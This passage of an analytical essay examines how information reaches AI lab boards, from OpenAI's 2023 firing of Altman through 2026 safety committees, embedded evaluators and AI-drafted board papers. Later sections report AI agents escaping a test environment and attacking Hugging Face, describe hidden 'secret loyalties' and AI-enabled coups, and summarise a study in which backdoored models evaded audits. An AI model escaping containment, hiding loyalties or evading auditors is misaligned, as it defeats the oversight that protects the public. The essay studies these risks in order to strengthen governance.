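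The directors would have found it difficult to give examples, because most of the written evidence came from Murati, whom they had just asked to serve as interim chief executive, and her screenshots would have identified her as the source. They may also have had legal reasons for saying little. Employees heard a serious accusation but no examples and, like the buyer in Milgrom's model, inferred that the board had little evidence. It had more than they thought, though they may have been right to doubt how well anyone had checked it.

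McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." She did not hear the calls herself. In a text exchange that became evidence at the trial, Altman asked Murati, the company's interim chief, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but that these were not extreme enough. Marcus defends her by distinguishing what the directors wanted from what they would accept in the worst case, and notes that they eventually gave way to save the company. That is a fair reading of the non-profit's purpose, but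 the remark did not help the directors, since it can hardly have reassured people who expected to lose their jobs.

The board also discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, joined a call about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Sutskever's account places them after Altman's removal and does not show that anyone had planned a merger beforehand, though Altman's supporters could see the talks as evidence that the directors had planned to hand the company to a competitor.

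Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them, which made threatening to resign much less risky. Hundreds of employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

To anyone outside the boardroom, Murati's and Sutskever's signatures must have looked like a retraction, because they knew the case against Altman best. But Murati told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. She feared that researchers would leave for Google's DeepMind or Musk's xAI. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He had also publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. Neither of them withdrew the accusations, and Murati testified that Altman continued to lead in the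 same way after he came back. They had changed their minds about what his removal would do to the company, but employees could not tell this from their signatures.

At this point the directors could not share what they knew, so Altman did not need to control the board's information. They had kept the inquiry secret to prevent him from stopping it. As a result, nobody outside a very small group was ready to believe the result. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

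### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and he disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Molo questioned him about the directors' accusations of dishonesty and of a toxic culture of lying. Altman mostly replied by asking to see the specific testimony or by saying that he was not aware of the accusations. This is a normal way to handle a hostile lawyer, but it does not answer the individual claims. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

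Altman also testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at any mental task. He said Musk had initially wanted total control of a for-profit OpenAI and had once suggested that control might pass to Musk's children. Altman had an obvious interest in saying this about the man suing him, but Sutskever had also found Musk's push for a controlling stake aggressive.

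Altman has conceded more outside court. Farrow said that in their interviews Altman talked about having had some problems of this kind, being a people pleaser and changing over time. Farrow's view is that Altman is "not that Machiavellian". Murati described him similarly but less sympathetically, saying he told different people different things depending on what he thought they wanted to hear. A chief executive like this would mislead directors without planning to, and might reassure each of them with something different.

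Altman could also have argued that he had reason to be careful with some of his directors, though he does not seem to have done so. Zilis had worked for Musk at three of his companies. Before she joined the board, she asked Musk whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" from OpenAI, and he said yes. She testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him once she became a director. But she did not tell Altman that Musk was the father of her twins until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish it. The board let her stay. A chief executive who suspected that his board might leak to a rival could withhold information in good faith, but the proper remedy would have been to raise the conflict with the other directors. That suspicion would not excuse a false statement about a safety review.

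### The WilmerHale review

The board that took over after Altman's return set up a special committee to look into the firing. Its members were Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated far more extensively than the old board had, interviewing dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewing more than 30,000 documents.

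In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The law firm found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the lawyers also concluded that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

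The criticism of the process is justified. Altman might have had a good answer on some points, and asking Kwon would have settled one of them. But Sutskever's fear that Altman would end the inquiry if he learned of it was not unreasonable, given what happened the following weekend. The directors could have finished their checks in secret and then heard Altman's side just before the vote, when he would have had little time to organise against them.

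The lawyers found that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal, but they accepted that the board could dismiss him because it no longer trusted him. They also found that the board's decision did not "arise out of" safety concerns. The decision could still have involved false statements about safety reviews, because a director who learns that a chief executive misreported a review may be less concerned about that model than about whether later reports will be accurate. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman's statements about ChatGPT, the fund, the enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo were true.

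OpenAI did not release the full report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. It is unclear whether a written report exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report", while OpenAI's summary mentions only that they briefed the committee several times. If the findings were oral, later directors can read only the summary that the company wrote for the public. A company can have good reasons not to put findings in writing, since a written report might help people suing it, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week earlier. But as with brief minutes, the next board to have doubts about Altman would have to start again.

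Sutskever knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he was too removed from the investigation to judge it. They had not previously worked for Altman, but they owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company. They therefore had reason to prefer a conclusion that let everyone move on, whether or not that influenced them.

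### Taylor and Summers reply

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed that AI companies could not govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting Toner and McCauley's account of events and citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not led to the firing. They wrote that WilmerHale's review had been thorough and that Toner and McCauley had contributed to it. They also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

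Marcus calls this misdirection. He argues that the old board never said it acted over an immediate safety danger, and that the reply did not address its complaint about candour. He is right that refuting the safety explanation does not answer the charge of lying, but the remark about Altman being forthcoming does respond to it and deserves some weight. Taylor and Summers had seen more of him in six months than most directors see of a chief executive in several years, and they had read or heard the case against him before forming their opinion.

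The new directors were judging Altman's candour from their own dealings with him, so they might not have known what he left out. By Toner's account, the old board had also accepted his explanations for years, and changed its mind only after learning from other people what he had omitted. Altman also had a strong reason to be open with the first directors to supervise him after his dismissal. The new directors could have made a stronger case by publishing what the review had found about a single checkable claim, such as what Kwon had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

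## What reaches AI lab boards now, and who can check it

OpenAI set up a board safety committee in May 2024, six months after the previous board dismissed Altman, and he was one of the committee's first members. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can now stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it learns about models mainly from the people who build them. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

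### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed in return for conditions not to oppose the change.

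Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its foundation. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

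These terms give Kolter more power than information. He receives the same regular materials the company sends its own directors, plus anything further it sends them about safety. He can also hear executives answer questions in person.

Another condition, which could matter more, requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists access to the company's employees among Delaware's conditions. On a generous reading, the committee could use this right to borrow engineers and run its own tests on an unreleased model. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers the restructuring a loss for the public, found no sign that the committee had done so. The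 foundation had hired people to run its grants, but apparently nobody to help its part-time directors supervise the company.

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Altman is one of the nine, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Most of the foundation's directors are therefore supervising themselves when they oversee the company's board, and they have already read the company's account of events.

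The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, and they may have the weakest legal claim to the company's records. Delaware's section 220(d) lets directors inspect the records of the corporation they serve, which in their case is the foundation. The California agreement partly makes up for this, but it gives the rights to attend meetings and receive papers to the committee's chair, Kolter, so Christiano would have to rely on the committee's general powers.

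Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's website presents both their companies as customers. A bank executive has little reason to protect a software supplier's chief executive just because the bank is a customer, so these ties seem less worrying than the overlap between the two boards.

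### An expert on the committee

Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the foundation's deadline to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021, later served as a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and then worked on AI safety for the American government.

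In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while calling the figures subjective. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He said his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

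Christiano's appointment weakens what Finkelstein called expert power, since a chief executive would struggle to dismiss his objections as naive. He can also recognise when a test result is missing, which most directors can't. He probably knows many safety researchers personally, and one of them might ring him with concerns. But he can only assess the tests he hears about, and a company that wanted to hide something from him would find it easier to leave it out than to argue with him about it.

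Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody pushed back. This is real evidence that the committee has influence, though OpenAI has not published which models were delayed or why. But the testimony concerns releases, and the worst safety failure of 2026 happened before release, while OpenAI was still training and testing.

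### When directors heard about the escaped agents

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, escaped a closed test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain dates the first messages on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models had reached the internet. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

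The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face about it until around 20 July, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, which cites Reuters. That was eight weeks after the internal team saw models online.

Much of this looks like a company that did not understand its own evidence, and a chief executive cannot hide from the board what nobody has told him. But some warnings did reach top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed them, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees are anonymous, though the Times says it saw the messages.

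It is not public whether anyone passed those emails, or the May and June findings, to the safety committee. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that does not establish when the committee first learned of the problem. If Kolter learned in July, the committee with the power to stop a model did not know until then that models were already getting out. If he learned in May, the committee would have to explain how it responded.

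The total number of escapes is also in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's directors could determine the number themselves by asking for the records. The safety committee could also require a monthly log of every escape, with a signed statement for any month that had none.

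Companies other than OpenAI have had such incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Google and Meta have also reported incidents. It is not publicly known when the directors of any of these companies first heard about the incidents.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

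Anthropic addresses the problem of friendly directors with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who hold no shares in the company. The trustees elect some of the directors, and their portion of the board was designed to grow into a majority. Shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only by a large majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has less say over who supervises him than most chief executives do. In 2025 he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sat on the board.

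The trust has much more to do with who the directors are than with what they know. Anthropic has to notify the trustees before certain major corporate changes, but nothing public describes a regular supply of safety information that does not come from management. In May 2025 the trustees appointed Reed Hastings, who had let directors sit in on executives' meetings when he ran Netflix. It is not public whether Anthropic's directors sit in on such meetings.

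Directors do receive reports under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, staff wrote assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead, and informed the board and the trust of their decision. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, who updated the board on serious cases. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a director, but the policy had no similar provision for reports about the chief executive. The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, who had founded the company with the chief executive. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports that it publishes. Outsiders can now scrutinize these reports, which helps directors, but Anthropic's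 own staff still write them.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its chief, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief, Sundar Pichai, and only Pichai reports to the board. Either man could therefore stop news of a problem at the lab from reaching the board through this chain. The extra layer could help if Hassabis were the dangerous one, because Pichai would have good reason to report him, but not if it were Pichai. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit about competition law.

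Even fully informed directors at Meta and xAI could be unable to act against the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg chairs and runs Meta and holds most of its shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. Elon Musk is in much the same position at xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026.

| Company | Who could dismiss the chief | Safety information that need not pass through the chief | Not public |
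|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | Answers to the safety committee's own questions; outside assessors' reports, with redactions | The committee's written mandate; when it heard about the escapes |
| Anthropic | The board, partly chosen by the trust | Staff reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | What the trustees receive, and how often |
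| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief, and above him a board whose founders hold most of the votes | None known that is specific to AI | Whether the lab's safety staff ever meet Alphabet's directors alone |
| Meta | In practice nobody, since Zuckerberg controls the vote | An outside assessor's reports, on privacy only | Whether any director hears from AI safety staff alone |
| xAI | In practice nobody, since Musk controls the vote | None known | Almost everything about how its directors follow safety |

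The answers to the safety committee's questions belong in the table only if Kolter asks staff directly. If he asks Altman's office, the answers belong with the board pack. The quarterly summaries of staff reports that California requires should also reach directors at most of these companies, usually through the executives.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, assessed seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whole whistleblowing policy. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

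### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

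In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account to the safety committee and two advisory bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he had followed the rules as they stood at the time, when the company was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had already asked to have removed, and said she reported it within minutes. They had also heard a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, but nobody at the company had ever raised it with them.

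Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, TRT Haber's Turkish summary of the Journal's reporting, adds that a spokesperson fully agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors and saying clearly how staff may work with them.

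No independent party has said which account is right, and a company has to be able to punish leaks. But the dismissals matter to the board even if the company was right about every detail, because staff who deal with outside investigators or directors have seen three colleagues who did so lose their jobs. The three say the line they were accused of crossing was never clear. A channel is independent only if the chief executive cannot punish people for using it, and it is hard to tell from outside whether these dismissals were such a punishment. The safety committee can find out by reading the company's file on the case and interviewing the three, which would take a few days.

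### What auditors have that safety assessors lack

Companies have long had to submit their accounts to outside checks. Until 2002, managers at American companies in practice chose the auditor and could reward it with other work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and its accounts turned out to be badly misleading.

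The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from managers. At every listed company, a committee made up only of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work, and the auditor reports to that committee. The auditor must tell the committee about other ways of accounting for an item that it discussed with management, so directors hear about arguments that don't appear in the final accounts. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act also made it illegal to mislead an auditor and created a public body to inspect auditors.

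This arrangement is limited because auditors examine accounts. KPMG, Wells Fargo's auditor, told senators in 2016 that it had known of improper sales practices at the bank and had concluded that they did not affect the financial statements, and it may well have been right. An AI company's auditor could likewise honestly approve the accounts while the chief executive was dismantling the safety team.

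Meta already has something closer to a safety auditor, but for privacy. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled a privacy case by accepting an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the order, an outside assessor checks the company's privacy programme, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what management says. It reports to a board committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot dismiss alone. Only that committee can remove the company's privacy compliance officers.

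Those terms meet most of the definition of an independent channel, at a company whose chief executive controls the shareholder vote. They did not make Meta behave well. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme and accused Meta of breaking the order, which Meta disputed. But the FTC could make that accusation partly because the assessor had told it something Meta had not. Nobody has imposed a comparable order for AI safety.

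### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company with access to its models and records. On 12 September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR test models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

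Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI chose Apollo for the assessment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the team will see code, data and training results and can question intermediate versions of models, but only for claims, models and periods agreed between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or practicality, but has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

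Apollo will publish its findings in two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how these affect its conclusions. Apollo may report what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This last right is valuable because it lets readers draw conclusions from the refusal, much as Milgrom's buyer would.

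The rules on talking to staff are the weak point for a board worried about its chief executive. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore couldn't discuss an odd instruction from senior leadership with Apollo without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

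OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a first attempt. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Nightingale's researchers were saying the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Mowshowitz seems right that people should be glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and that it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

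METR has more freedom in one respect, because it sets its own priorities within the training run it will examine. OpenAI chose that run, the company's largest of its kind to date. Goodfire is the closest to OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

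Even with perfect access, these assessors would be looking for models that work against their developers, which is what all four of Apollo's questions concern. A model that obeyed a dangerous chief executive could pass every test. The assessors might still come across evidence of the chief executive's actions, such as an unexplained change to the training data, but they aren't hired to look for it. The safety committee could change that by adding a question about unusual instructions and access to the contract, and by receiving the reports before anyone redacts them. It could also choose the assessors itself, as an audit committee chooses auditors.

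The Accord might push companies that way. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley arrangement has the same parts. That arrangement worked because the committee hired the auditor and the law punished companies that evaded the rules, whereas the Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A chief executive who chose a lenient auditor and told it what to look at would risk some embarrassment.

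### Whether the companies can govern themselves

In the Economist article where they blamed the pressure of profit, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had once hoped a company with an unusual structure and a public mission could supervise itself, but now wanted governments to write rules. They warned that bad rules could burden small companies and that large companies would try to shape the rules.

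The emails the Times saw fit their argument better than anything that happened in 2023. According to the Times, the executives did not dispute that monitoring was thin, but said there was no time. Kolter's two delays are evidence against the argument, because a committee inside the company slowed a product down and nobody stopped the committee. A defender of self-government could add that OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack with outside help and published findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI did this after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

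Toner returned to the subject in November 2026, in an interview on the Decoder podcast. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again. Asked whether he was trustworthy, she said that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in quite bad shape, and she argued for structures that involve more people. In the same interview she criticised parts of the AI safety community for underestimating how well society adapts to dangerous knowledge.

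OpenAI's answer has shifted over time. Taylor and Summers mostly contested the two women's account of Altman. After the Hugging Face attack, the company wrote to California's governor asking for stronger rules, including independent audits and controls for shutting systems down, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), argue that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", with AI in many hands and society building up its defences, as it did with seat belts and better roads. That is a reasonable case for releasing products widely, but it does not address who inside the company can use a model before its release, which is where a dangerous chief executive would have the advantage.

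The better objection to Toner and McCauley is that regulators also depend on the company for information. California relied on what OpenAI told it when it accepted the restructuring, and a year later complained in court that the company was stonewalling. The state's attorney general may meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter, but the agenda is worked out with the company in advance, much like a board meeting. States also have their own interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it in OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

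A regulator still has two advantages over OpenAI's directors in 2023. It can compel answers, as the FTC did on 14 October when it served formal demands for documents on OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees cannot undo its decisions by threatening to resign. It can also act on a company such as Meta or xAI, where no director could remove the chief executive. California's suit names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so Kolter and Christiano will probably see what the state's investigators have found. That would give them information about OpenAI's safety that Altman did not write, though they would be reading it as the state's opponents in the lawsuit.

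## AI systems that write the reports boards read

Companies have started to use AI systems to draft the papers their directors read, and directors use similar systems to shorten them. Both practices give a chief executive new ways to slant the board's information. But directors can also use these systems to examine records that the chief executive never meant to summarise for them.

Directors have adopted AI quickly. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* describes a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise the board pack or other meeting materials, and 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use. OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, reports that 92% of directors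 use AI, up from 69% in its 2025 survey. NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* reports that three in four of the 777 Norwegian board members who answered a survey used AI, but people who like the technology were probably more likely to respond.

There is less evidence on who drafts board papers. Diligent, another board-software firm, reports a poll in which about 40% of companies' top lawyers used AI to automate and draft documents, but it doesn't say how many of these were board papers. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed governance staff that spring about AI use by directors and management. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and that most respondents were unsure whether their directors used it. A chief executive cannot control an AI tool that a director uses privately,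 but the tool can only summarize what is already in the board pack.

### From raw records to summary

A quarterly safety report at an AI company might start with engineers recording incidents, test results and requests for exceptions as they happen. An AI system reads those records and drafts 20 pages. A manager edits the draft, an executive approves it, and a director's software shortens it to one page. Someone could slant the result at seven points in this process.

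| Point | A change that would slant the report | Who would have to know | What might give it away later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the system may read | Moving some incidents into a restricted folder | Whoever asks and one administrator | The log of permission changes |
| Standing instructions | Telling the system to include only "confirmed" incidents | One person with editing rights | Earlier versions of the instructions |
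| Training | Training the system on examples that avoid a subject | Usually several engineers | The training data |
| The request | Asking for several drafts and keeping the mildest | The person asking | The discarded drafts |
| Human editing | Cutting a paragraph | The editor | Saved versions of the document |
| Logs | Deleting them after a month | Legal and technical staff | The deletion rule, but not what it deleted |
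| The director's summary | Setting the board's software to favour management's highlights | One administrator | The software's settings |

Standing instructions are text that an operator writes once and the system processes before every request. They are probably the easiest point for a chief executive to exploit, because the people who read the drafts normally don't see them. An instruction to include only confirmed incidents also sounds like good practice, but it could remove every incident the company has chosen not to investigate. Restricting the records the system can read takes slightly more help, but a chief executive can cite security or legal privilege, and the administrator who changes the permission need not know that it affects a board paper.

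A manager can also get a favourable draft without giving any improper instruction. Suppose the system leaves a particular incident out of 30% of its drafts because it varies its wording and emphasis. A manager who asks for ten drafts has about a 97% chance of getting at least one that omits the incident, and can truthfully say the system wrote it.

A chief executive would usually find it hard to secretly change how the company's AI system is trained. Most companies buy their AI systems from a developer and cannot alter the basic model, though many can adjust it with their own examples. If those examples are old board papers that the chief executive approved, the system will probably reproduce the chief executive's preferences, even if no one intends it to. At a company that builds its own models, a chief executive might need only a few trusted engineers to change the training secretly.

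Using AI also helps directors, because a system needs its instructions in writing. If an AI system had drafted the Wells Fargo slides from which a dismissal figure disappeared, its log would show who asked for the deletion and when. The log is useful only if the chief executive cannot delete it, so the audit committee could decide when logs may be deleted and have an outside firm keep a copy. Company lawyers will object, as they do to detailed minutes, that the logs could help people suing the company.

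### What summaries change without instructions

AI systems sometimes change the meaning of what they summarise, even when no one steers them. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) checked whether AI summaries of news interviews and Amazon product reviews kept the positive, neutral or negative slant of the originals. Most of the models changed the slant in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and Phi-3-mini, a small model, did so in 34.5%. In the interviews, neutral texts became negative in 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries, and negative texts became neutral at least as often. A chief executive would welcome a summary that made a negative incident report neutral. These models were already old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

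A summary can leave out the limits on a finding as well as whole facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for conclusions broader than the original text supported. Three of the best-known models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such claims, and asking the models for accuracy tended to increase overgeneralisation. In a safety report, a model could turn "the filter blocked the attacks we tried in English" into "the filter blocks attacks".

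The third problem is flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Those users were asking for advice, so the result does not show that a system drafting reports for a chief executive would write favorably about that executive, but it gives directors a reason to check whether it does.

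Human assistants also flatter, soften and leave things out, as Wells Fargo's managers did. But a company might use a single AI system for every department, and the reports from safety, legal and finance would then share its tendencies and appear to confirm one another.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person's interests over those of the organisation it works for. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, some of whom refuse or reveal the plan. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work instead. An AI workforce might openly obey a single leader, or that leader might have sole access to the most capable systems. A secret loyalty would be harder to notice because the system would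 behave normally for everybody else. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on, so one successful attempt might affect later models.

If this is right, an AI system that was loyal to the chief executive and drafted the board's papers would be the chief's best means of controlling what the board sees. It could produce accurate summaries for years and leave out only the records that implicated the chief. Its standing instructions and logs would contain no request to omit those records, because nobody would have needed to type one.

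Researchers have tested only small parts of this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of an openly available model, Qwen-2.5, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users whose extreme views would help this politician if acted on, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. They showed this behaviour in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

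Auditors then tested the models through conversation, without examining their training data or internal workings. They tried each of five techniques 30 times on each model and found nothing when they did not know which politician the model favoured. An automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the trained models from unmodified ones. When the auditors knew the politician, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. For models whose training data contained a smaller share of the harmful examples, the rate was 3% or zero.

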